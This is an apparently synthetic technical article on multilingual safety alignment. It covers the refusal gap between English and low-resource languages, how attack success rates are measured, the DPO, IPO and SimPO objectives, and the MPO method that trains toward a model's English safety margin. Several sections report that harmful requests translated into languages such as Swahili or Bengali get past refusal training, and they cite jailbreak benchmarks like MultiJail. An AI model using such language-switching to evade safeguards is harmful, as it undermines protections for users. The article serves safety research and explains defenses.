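# Preference optimization that uses a model's English safety margin as the target for its other languages

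## Why safety training in English does not fully reach other languages

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, in which English is more common than most other languages. Its developers then train it to act as an assistant. Part of this second stage, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and developers usually conduct and test it in English first. The refusals only partly carry over to other languages, so a model can refuse a request in English but answer the same request in Swahili or Yoruba.

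One family of training methods tries to fix this by using the model's own English behavior as the standard for its other languages. English is called the anchor language, and the languages to be made safer are called target languages. Some of these methods measure the English safety margin, which is how much more likely, per token, the model is to produce a safe response than an unsafe one in English. They then train the model toward the same margin in the target languages.

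### The size of the gap

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on harmful requests in 23 languages. They classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a rough measure of how much training text each language has. Languages above 1% counted as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests across ten high-resource languages (English and nine others) and 43.9% across six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

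Models vary widely around this average. Refusals fell from 83.5% to 32.5% in Llama-3.1 and from 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen2.5, but only from 94.5% to 70.3% in Gemma-2. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, at 9.8% in the low-resource languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, shows a similar drop, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%.

The largest commercial models mostly no longer have this problem, at least for plain translated requests. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, on 13 mostly recent models. Across all 13, 24.5% of responses were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Gemini 3 Pro was less safe there by 2.8 percentage points, Mistral Large 3 by 8.8 points, and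 the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 17.4 points.

English is not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations (a model plus its sampling settings) of closed models and found that 22, including all 16 Grok configurations, were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Gemma-2-9B's gap was 0.7 points in the MultiJail rerun but 24 points in the measurements of Aziz and colleagues, so such figures can depend heavily on the test. The choice of languages probably explains part of the difference. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, which MultiJail includes, but only 54.9% in Burmese, which it does not. Aziz and colleagues also counted refusals, while the MultiJail rerun counted unsafe replies, and a muddled reply may be neither.

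The reason the refusals go missing is less clear. Aziz and colleagues looked at hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it reads. They averaged these vectors over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, and used the difference as a "harmfulness" direction. A prompt's position along that direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. But harmful requests in these languages sat lower on the scale, so they less often reached the range where the model refuses. When the researchers pushed hidden states along the direction, many refusals came back.

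Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic result with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful prompts mostly produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produced in English; the exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The two studies used different prompts and layers, and the first found its direction using ten languages pooled together, while the second used only English. Both found that the signal is weaker outside English, but they disagree on how much of it remains.

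### Translated safety data as the obvious remedy

An obvious way to extend safety training beyond English is to translate the data and train again. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, on a machine-translated dataset of human preferences. Training the model to imitate good responses cut its rate of harmful responses from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer, lowered the high-resource rate to 66.0% and the low-resource rate only to 78.0%.

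Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model sees little text in these languages. But they used a fairly small translation model, and poor translations into languages such as Kamba or Igbo could also have limited the gains. Comparing results for high- and low-resource languages cannot separate these two causes.

Collecting preference data directly in each language would avoid translation, but very little of this data exists. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists this shortage among the causes of a persistent safety gap. Translation can remove the harmful meaning from a request, and the training data then pairs a refusal with an innocent question. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced one of the main English-anchored methods, notes that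 machine translations can contain odd phrasing and wrong content, and that preference training is sensitive to such noise.

More translated data does not necessarily help either. In one Hindi study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

### Preference pairs and the reference model

These methods train on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the "winner"), and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the "loser"). In safety data, the preferred response is safe, often a refusal, and the dispreferred one is unsafe. The pair records which response is better, but not by how much.

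PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset, is a common source of preference pairs on safety questions. Zhao and colleagues took 100 examples from it and had the model write a refusal to each harmful prompt. They paired each refusal with the unsafe response from the dataset, then used Google Translate to translate the prompts and responses into six languages. Together with the English originals, this gave a very small training set of 700 pairs.

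To learn from a pair, a model needs a way to score the two responses. It writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

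Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Each term is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Dividing the total by $|y|$ gives the average log-probability per token, which removes most of this effect.

The difference matters for safety because refusals are usually short and harmful answers are usually long. Suppose a 10-token refusal has a total of −12 and a 100-token harmful answer has a total of −90. The refusal has the much higher total, but the harmful answer has the higher score per token, −0.9 against −1.2.

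Many methods also keep a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before training. They use it to measure and limit how much training changes the model.

### Three earlier objectives: DPO, IPO and SimPO

**DPO.** Ordinary RLHF has two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

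$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $r$ is the reward. For any reward, the best language model under the RLHF objective has a known form: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Let $\rho(y)$ stand for the probability that the model in training gives a response, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it:

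$$\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

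The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and has the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The effect weakens as the difference between the two responses grows, but never reaches zero. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's tendency to over-optimize to this lack of a limit, which lets the reward grow until it outweighs the reference model's influence.

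**IPO.** Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization in 2023 with this weakness in mind. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives their reasoning: the separate reward model had also been a brake on training, and without it DPO can end in a model that puts nearly all its probability on a single response. IPO replaces the open-ended push with a squared error:

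$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the model's log-ratio, which is the log-probability it gives $y_w$ minus the one it gives $y_l$, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-ratio for the same pair. The loss is zero when the model's preference for $y_w$ exceeds the reference model's preference by exactly $1/(2\tau)$. Exceeding this margin raises the loss as much as falling short of it by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues tried values of $\tau$ from 0.01 to 1.0 in their comparison of methods, which correspond to margins from 50 down to 0.5.

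The target therefore depends on the reference model's log-ratio, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. Suppose the reference model prefers an unsafe Swahili response, with a log-ratio of −5, and the chosen margin is 2. IPO's target is then −3, so a model that reaches it exactly still prefers the unsafe response. A weak language needs a larger margin than a strong one to reach the same log-ratio.

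**SimPO.** Simple preference optimization, which *SimPO* (2024) introduced, does away with the reference model. When a model writes, it follows its own probabilities, whereas DPO's reward compares them with another model's. Under DPO a response can thus earn the higher reward and still be the less likely one. SimPO uses the log-probability per token as the reward instead. With the notation of *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the loss for one pair is

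$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, which Zhao and colleagues set between 1.0 and 1.6 in their tests. Because the loss keeps the same $\sigma$ as DPO, the pressure to widen the margin weakens once it passes $\gamma$ but doesn't stop, unlike in IPO.

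The DPO, IPO and SimPO formulas have no term for language. Someone who trains on translated pairs with one of these methods picks $\beta$, $\tau$ or $\gamma$, respectively, once, and the same constant applies to a clean English pair and a garbled Bengali one.

### The test sets and the attack success rate

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail from 315 harmful English prompts. Native speakers translated the prompts into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai and three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and other native speakers checked a sample. GPT-4 at the time gave unsafe responses to 0.95% of the English prompts and 10.16% of the prompts in the low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues later found severe mistranslations in the set. These account for some of its strangest results,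 but translation quality overall explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps between languages.

AdvBench-X is a translation of AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful instructions. It includes Japanese, which MultiJail lacks. CSRT tests code-switching, the mixing of languages within one message, with up to ten languages per query.

The main studies of English-anchored training report results on these sets as an attack success rate (ASR). Zhao and colleagues compute it in three steps:

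1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translates each response into English.
2. GPT-4o sorts the response into one of three classes: safe (a meaningful refusal), unsafe, or invalid (irrelevant to the prompt or not natural language).
3. The unsafe and invalid responses together, divided by all responses, give the ASR.

The procedure follows Deng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 as judge agreed closely with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). It differs in the last step, where Deng and colleagues report an unsafe rate that doesn't count invalid responses as failures. Shen and colleagues also exclude these responses from the total. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) uses ASR to mean the rate of harmful responses alone, and separately reports how often the model understood the prompt.

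Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts, refuses 60, answers 25 harmfully and produces nonsense for 15. The four papers would score it as follows:

| Paper | Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Attack success rate | (25 + 15) / 100 | 40% |
| Deng and colleagues | Unsafe rate | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| Shen and colleagues | Harmful rate | 25 / 85 | 29% |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Attack success rate | 25 / 100 | 25% |

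The four scores would be nearly the same in English, where a capable model seldom writes nonsense, but they can differ widely in a language the model handles very poorly. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared four open models in English and Somali, and for three of them most of the Somali output was too unclear to count as either refusing or complying.

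## The safety margin and how well it tracks refusals

The attack success rate describes what a model writes. The safety margin instead describes how likely a model finds two responses that already exist. To compute it, Zhao and colleagues take a preference pair, work out each response's average log-probability per token, and subtract the unsafe response's average from the safe one's:

$$m = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

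This is the difference between two SimPO rewards, without the constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The prompt and both responses are in the same language, and the average over many pairs gives one margin per language. (Some related methods measure a margin between hidden states instead.)

### A worked example

Suppose a safe reply has 20 tokens with a log-probability of −0.6 each, and an unsafe reply has 120 tokens at −2.2 each. The margin is −0.6 − (−2.2) = 1.6. Each token has a probability of about 0.55 in the safe reply and about 0.11 in the unsafe one, a ratio of roughly five. A margin of zero means that both replies are equally likely per token, and a negative margin means that the unsafe reply is more likely per token.

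Without the division by length, the totals are −12 and −264, a difference of 252. Now replace the unsafe reply with one twice as long:

| Unsafe reply | Difference between totals | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 120 tokens at −2.2 | 252 | 1.6 |
| 240 tokens at −2.2 | 516 | 1.6 |
| 240 tokens at −0.5 | 108 | −0.1 |

In the second row, the difference between totals doubles only because the reply is longer. In the third row, the unsafe reply is slightly more likely per token than the refusal, but the refusal is still far more likely in total.

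The difference between totals is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write this exact refusal than this exact harmful answer. But a harmful answer can take an enormous number of wordings, each very improbable, and any of them would count as a failure. Comparing only one of them with a short refusal is therefore a poor way to estimate how often the model refuses.

### Margins and attack success rates in six languages

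Zhao and colleagues took 100 random items from PKU-SafeRLHF, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. They computed the average margin in each language, then gave the models the prompts and measured the ASR. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any further training. Each cell gives the margin, then the ASR:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
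|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58, 9% | 2.32, 0% | 1.87, 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36, 22% | 0.69, 9% | 1.81, 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60, 15% | 0.76, 4% | 0.78, 20% |
| Korean | 0.29, 50% | 0.44, 14% | 0.69, 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04, 55% | 0.42, 24% | 0.14, 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05, 57% | 0.41, 26% | 0.20, 98% |

In 42 of the table's 45 comparisons between two languages in the same model, the language with the larger margin has the lower attack success rate. The exceptions are Bengali and Swahili in Llama-3.1, the same two languages in Qwen2.5, and English and Chinese in Qwen2.5. Only Bengali and Swahili in Qwen2.5 are a clear exception, because the other two pairs differ by just 2 or 4 points, which could easily be chance with only 100 prompts.

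The margin is much worse at predicting the attack success rate (ASR) itself. In Llama-3.1, the margin falls by 1.22 from English to Chinese, and the ASR rises by 13 points. From Chinese to Korean, the margin falls by only 0.07, but the ASR rises by 28 points. Models with similar margins can also have different ASRs. In Arabic, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 have nearly identical margins, but their ASRs are 4% and 20%.

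The ordering also depends somewhat on the prompts. On MultiJail, the untrained Llama-3.1 had an ASR of 52.4% in Korean, 49.5% in Bengali and 37.8% in Swahili. Korean had the highest ASR of the six languages, although its margin on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs is about six times Swahili's. English, Arabic and Chinese remained the three safest, in the same order as their margins.

### The DPO form loses the pattern

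DPO has its own implicit reward, and it gives another way to define a margin. With $\rho$ again standing for the model's probability divided by the reference model's, this version is

$$m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]$$

Zhao and colleagues computed the safety margin for the same data with $\beta = 1$. As the reference model, they used each model's base version, which had been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant.

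In Llama-3.1, English scored 27.02, below Arabic (27.85), Swahili (29.77) and Bengali (32.21). By this measure, Bengali would be safer than English, although its ASR is 55% and English's is 9%. In Qwen2.5, Swahili had the highest score, 23.77, even though the model failed on 98 of 100 Swahili prompts. Gemma-2 kept part of the pattern, with English far ahead at 214.57, but Swahili (96.60) scored above Arabic (88.46) despite a much higher ASR.

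The researchers offer three explanations:

1. **A mismatch with generation.** This is the objection that led to SimPO: DPO's reward is not what a model follows when it writes.
2. **The wrong reference model.** DPO is meant to use the model from just before preference training, after it has learned to imitate good responses. Developers of these models have not released that version, so the base model had to stand in.
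3. **Length.** The DPO form does not divide by the number of tokens, so long unsafe responses can distort it.

All three are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate them, because the DPO form both adds a reference model and drops the division by length. Testing a margin with only one of these changes would show which matters more.

Suppose the base model, which serves as the reference, favors an unsafe Bengali reply by 40 in total log-probability, and the finished model favors it by 8. The DPO form gives a large positive score of 32 because later training moved the model toward the safe reply, even though the finished model still prefers the unsafe one. The DPO form measures how far training shifted the preference, while the safety margin measures the finished model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* makes the same distinction and treats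 the model's own ranking as more important in practice.

### A positive margin does not guarantee a refusal

All 18 margins in the table are positive, even in languages where the model fails on more than half of the prompts. Each margin is an average, so it can be positive even when many pairs are negative. More fundamentally, the margin compares two fixed texts, and the model can write something else when it answers a prompt.

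Zhao and colleagues' margin only partly matches the likelihood that governs generation, despite their claim that it matches. A model picks each token according to its ordinary probabilities, and no step divides by the length of the finished reply. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood.

The difference can be large. For example, a 20-token refusal whose first token has a probability of 0.01 and whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has an average log-probability of about −0.28. If the unsafe reply averages −1.0, the margin is 0.72, which is higher than Llama-3.1's margin in any language but English. Yet the model would begin this refusal only about once in a hundred tries. The margin is still high because averaging spreads the first token's low log-probability over all 20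 tokens.

Measurements on older models also show that how a model scores responses is only loosely connected to what it writes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tested four preference-trained chat models of about 7 billion parameters. On response pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, the models gave the preferred response the higher per-token score only 53% to 54% of the time, barely above chance. When scores were totaled rather than averaged per token, the figure was 40% to 42%. These pairs concern general quality rather than safety, where the contrast between a refusal and a harmful answer is probably sharper.

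The same researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO and tracked how often it ranked the given pairs correctly and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the replies it generated. Both rose at first, but as the model moved further from its starting point, its rankings kept improving while its replies got worse. A rising margin is therefore better evidence of improvement early in training than late.

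### The margin depends on the pair

The margin depends on which unsafe response is used. In the worked example, an unsafe response scoring −1.4 per token instead of −2.2 would cut the margin from 1.6 to 0.8, with no change to the model. Machine translation can also change the margin, because clumsy wording lowers a response's probability whether or not the response is safe. If the wording lowers the refusal's score more than the harmful answer's, the margin shrinks for reasons unrelated to safety.

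In the training pairs of Zhao and colleagues, only the English refusals are in the model's own words. The measurement probably used the same pairs, because Llama-3.1's English average is 1.58 in both the training pairs and the measurement. A model tends to assign high probability to its own words, so this could inflate the English margin. But it can't fully explain the differences between languages, because Qwen2.5's margin in Chinese is 1.81, almost as high as its 1.87 in English, even though the Chinese refusals would be translations.

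If the pairs were the same, each model was also scored on refusals it had written itself. Part of the difference between Llama-3.1's margins and Gemma-2's would then come from the texts rather than the models.

### Why Qwen2.5 fails more often in Swahili than in Bengali

Qwen2.5's ASR is 98% in Swahili and 69% in Bengali, even though its margins (0.20 in Swahili and 0.14 in Bengali) suggest that Swahili should be slightly safer. The untrained model also had a higher ASR in Swahili than in Bengali on MultiJail (98.1% and 73.0%) and AdvBench-X (99.0% and 57.6%), so the pattern is not specific to the 100 prompts.

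One likely reason is that Qwen2.5 barely functions in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues report that in both languages it often produces text unrelated to the prompt, which their ASR counts as a failure. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation scored from 1 to 10, the model got 4.49 in Bengali but only 2.37 in Swahili. On grade-school math problems it got 35.2% right in Bengali and 6.4% in Swahili.

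The margin compares only a refusal with a harmful answer, so it doesn't account for nonsense output. The margin could favor the refusal even when the model produces neither. The ASR does not show how many of the 98 Swahili failures were harmful.

Some of the correlation between margin and ASR across the six languages could reflect a model's general ability in each language. A model that handles a language poorly is likely to have both a small margin, because it distinguishes poorly between the two responses, and a high ASR, because it often misunderstands the prompt. Six languages and three models are too few to tell how much of the correlation this explains.

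### Languages that need more tokens

The division by length may be a second reason. A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a vocabulary built from text that is usually mostly English, so common English words become single tokens while words in other languages break into several pieces.

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared translations of the same sentences. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, Bengali needed 5.85 times as many tokens as English, and Chinese needed 1.30 times as many. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found a ratio of 1.73 for Arabic on news text. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) found that the average Bengali token covers less than one character with the Llama 3 tokenizer.

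This can shrink a margin without any change in how strongly the model prefers the safe reply. Go back to the worked example, with totals of −12 for the safe reply and −264 for the unsafe one. Suppose a translation keeps these totals but needs five times as many tokens:

- The safe reply now has 100 tokens and averages −0.12.
- The unsafe reply has 600 tokens and averages −0.44.
- The margin is 0.32 instead of 1.6.

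Subtracting one average from the other does not remove the problem, because the extra tokens shrink both averages by the same factor.

Per-token scores are not comparable when the text is split into tokens differently, but scores are comparable if their denominator does not depend on the splitting. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces this general rule to a 2019 piece by Mielke.

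*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested the problem with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other. Test texts split into more tokens tended to look better because their average loss per token was lower (rank correlation −0.93). Much of this correlation came from differences in vocabulary size. The correlation between token count and the total loss over a whole sentence was only −0.19 and not statistically significant.

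The same study found the problem in large multilingual models. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, was trained on little Russian, but its per-token score was better in Russian than in English, Chinese or Arabic because its tokenizer breaks Russian into many small pieces.

These studies measured how well models predict ordinary text, so applying them to safety margins is an inference. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) counted the tokens Qwen2.5 uses for 1,997 parallel news sentences, which allows a rough check for that model. In the table below, the adjusted margin is the original margin multiplied by the language's token count and divided by the English count. The adjusted margins are calculated from the two papers' published figures and appear in neither paper.

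| Language | Tokens per sentence | Margin | Adjusted margin | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.6 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 27.2 | 1.81 | 1.85 | 9% |
| Arabic | 44.2 | 0.78 | 1.30 | 20% |
| Korean | 45.7 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 21% |
| Bengali | 130.7 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 69% |
| Swahili | 51.5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 98% |

After the adjustment, Bengali's margin is larger than Swahili's, which matches their attack success rates. The explanation from invalid responses could also be true. The adjustment assumes that refusals and harmful answers need extra tokens in the same proportion as news sentences, which may not hold.

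For Llama-3.1, the same calculation raises Bengali's margin from 0.04 to about 0.23. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found 2.46 tokens per word in Swahili and 1.23 in English. With these counts, Swahili's margin rises from 0.05 to about 0.10. Tokenization could therefore explain a good part of Bengali's very low margin, but correcting for it still leaves both languages far below the English margin of 1.58.

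Using total log-probabilities, as *Apples to Apples?* recommends for ordinary text, would bring back the length problem from the worked example. One compromise would be to divide each response's total by the number of tokens in its English version. Long answers would still be divided by a larger number than short refusals, but that number would be the same in every language. The choice matters for any method that trains toward the English margin. With Llama's tokenizer, a Bengali margin of 1.58 per token would mean a preference almost six times as strong, over the whole reply, as the same margin in English.

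## Reward-gap matching: the MPO objective step by step

Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO) measures the original model's safety margin on an English example and trains the model toward the same margin on a translation of that example. The "reward gap" in the name is the safety margin.

### The training data

MPO needs each preference pair in English and in every target language. Zhao and colleagues made 700 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, consisting of 100 in English and their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili.

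The researchers trained each model (Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5) on refusals it had written itself, so that training would stay close to its actual behavior. A refusal from another source might use phrases that the model rarely produces. Google Translate produced the wording in the six target languages, so those refusals match the model's behavior less closely.

MPO needs a preferred and a dispreferred response in each target language, although Lemofouet and colleagues suggest otherwise in their review. Computing a Swahili margin, for example, requires both a Swahili refusal and a Swahili unsafe answer. MPO does save people from judging the responses again in Swahili, but so does DPO on translated pairs. MPO also needs an English version of every pair to supply the target, whereas DPO can learn from a Swahili pair with no counterpart in any other language.

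In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) group MPO with DPO and SimPO as methods that need response pairs in the language of each query. To rerun these methods on their own queries, they had GPT-4o write one safe and one unsafe response to each query in its own language. They put the cost of this data at \$1,200, compared with \$650 for safe responses alone. The responses in different languages were therefore probably not translations of each other, which departs from the original method.

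### The two parts of the loss

For one example and one target language, MPO computes the loss as follows:

1. The frozen reference model scores the two English responses. Their difference per token is the English margin, $m_{\text{en}}$.
2. The model in training scores the two translated responses, which gives the target language's margin, $m_t$.
3. The first part of the loss is the squared difference between $\beta m_t$ and $m_{\text{en}}$, where $\beta$ is a constant.
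4. Both models read the English prompt. The second part, the retention term, is the squared distance between their hidden states at the last token.

The full loss adds the two parts with equal weight and averages over all examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \big(\beta\, m_t - m_{\text{en}}\big)^2 + \lVert h_{\text{en}} - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\text{en}}$ is the hidden state of the model in training and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the frozen copy. The English margin for each example stays constant during training.

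The target margin differs from one example to the next. Suppose the original model has an English margin of 2.4 on one prompt and 0.7 on another. With $\beta = 1$, MPO pulls the Swahili margin toward 2.4 on the first prompt and toward 0.7 on the second. With IPO or SimPO, the developer chooses one constant for both prompts.

The retention term is meant to protect the model's other abilities. SimPO has no such term, and *SimPO* gives three reasons it can work without one: small learning rates, training data that covers many topics and tasks, and the general robustness of large models. MPO also uses small learning rates, but its training data consists entirely of harmful requests, so it needs a retention term more than SimPO does.

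### One training step

A gradient shows how the loss changes when the model's parameters change. Training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. Write the first part of the loss as $z^2$, with $z = \beta m_t - m_{\text{en}}$. The English margin is fixed, so only $m_t$ depends on the parameters $\theta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, z^2 = 2z\,\nabla_\theta z = 2\beta\,\big(\beta\, m_t - m_{\text{en}}\big)\,\nabla_\theta m_t$$

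The last factor contains the two responses:

$$\nabla_\theta m_t = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

A step along $\nabla_\theta m_t$ makes the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one, and a step against it does the reverse. The bracketed weight, $\beta m_t - m_{\text{en}}$, sets the direction and size of the step.

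Llama-3.1's average margin is 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, so with $\beta = 1$ the weight is 0.05 − 1.58 = −1.53. The gradient is twice the weight times $\nabla_\theta m_t$, or −3.06 $\nabla_\theta m_t$. Training moves against the gradient, so the Swahili margin rises. The weight shrinks to −0.58 when that margin reaches 1.00 and to zero at 1.58. If the margin reaches 2.00, the weight is +0.42, and the next step lowers the margin.

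In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues write that a model whose target margin is above the English one is "nudged to preserve or even enlarge its current gap". Their gradient contradicts this. The weight is positive in this case, so training reduces the margin, and does so more strongly the further the margin is above the English one. Their main text fits the formula better because it describes the weight as setting both the direction and the size of the update.

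The mistake matters because it hides a way that MPO could make a model less safe. Suppose the original model has a margin of −0.3 on one English pair but 0.5 on the Arabic translation. The weight is +0.8, so MPO trains the model to prefer the unsafe Arabic response, as it already does in English. The published averages don't show how many pairs are like this. Such pairs are probably uncommon, because the English refusals are in the model's own words and should score well.

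The weight also determines how strongly MPO trains each language. Calculated from the average margins, Llama-3.1's starting weights are −0.98 in Arabic, −1.22 in Chinese, −1.29 in Korean, −1.53 in Swahili and −1.54 in Bengali. The weights for Swahili and Bengali, the weakest languages, are thus about 1.6 times as large in magnitude as Arabic's.

MPO only partly avoids the noise in translated preferences, though Zhao and colleagues see the English margin as a clean signal that replaces them. The target comes from clean English text, but the margin that training adjusts still comes from the translation. A garbled translation can produce a low margin, and MPO then gives that pair a large weight. In the researchers' tests, MPO still outperformed the other methods at three levels of translation quality.

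Within a pair, dividing by length gives each refusal token more weight when the refusal is the shorter response. If the refusal has 20 tokens and the unsafe answer has 120, each refusal token counts for 1/20 and each answer token for 1/120, a sixfold difference. This makes sense given how much a refusal depends on a few words.

### The target is the English margin divided by β

The weight is zero when $\beta m_t = m_{\text{en}}$, so the margin that MPO aims for is

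$$m_t^* = \frac{m_{\text{en}}}{\beta}$$

Only with $\beta = 1$ is this the English margin itself. Zhao and colleagues chose 1.0 for Llama-3.1 and 1.5 for the other two models. Applied to the average English margins, their choices give these targets:

| Model | β | English margin | Target for other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.5 | 2.32 | 1.55 |
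| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 |

In Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, then, the method aims at two thirds of the anchor's margin. (Qwen2.5's main results come from a run with Chinese as the anchor, where the average target would be about 1.21.)

The researchers introduce $\beta$ as a factor that balances and stabilizes training, without mentioning that it moves the target. It does both. The gradient can also take the form

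$$2\beta^2\left(m_t - \frac{m_{\text{en}}}{\beta}\right)\nabla_\theta m_t$$

Raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.5 lowers the target by a third and makes the gradient 2.25 times as large at any given distance from the target. Either change could explain why 1.5 suited two of the models. A separate multiplier on the squared error would scale the gradient while leaving the target at the English margin.

The search covered 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and the best value was always 1.0 or 1.5. None of these values sets the target above the English margin, so these runs don't show whether a larger margin in the target language would be safer.

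A side experiment with Qwen2.5, using English as the anchor, offers a rough check on the overshoot argument. If it used the same $\beta = 1.5$ as the main run, the average target would be 1.25. Qwen2.5's Chinese margin starts at 1.81, so training should lower it. Chinese ASR did get worse, rising from 10.2% to 13.7% on MultiJail and from 1.4% to 3.5% on AdvBench-X, and no other language got worse on both benchmarks. However, such small changes could have other causes.

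The formula describes the loss's target, which training may not reach. With two passes over the data in batches of eight, MPO makes fewer than 200 updates, at learning rates between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁷. All examples also share one set of parameters, so an update that improves the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. Zhao and colleagues report that MPO raised the margin more than DPO did in every language and narrowed the difference between English and low-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali.

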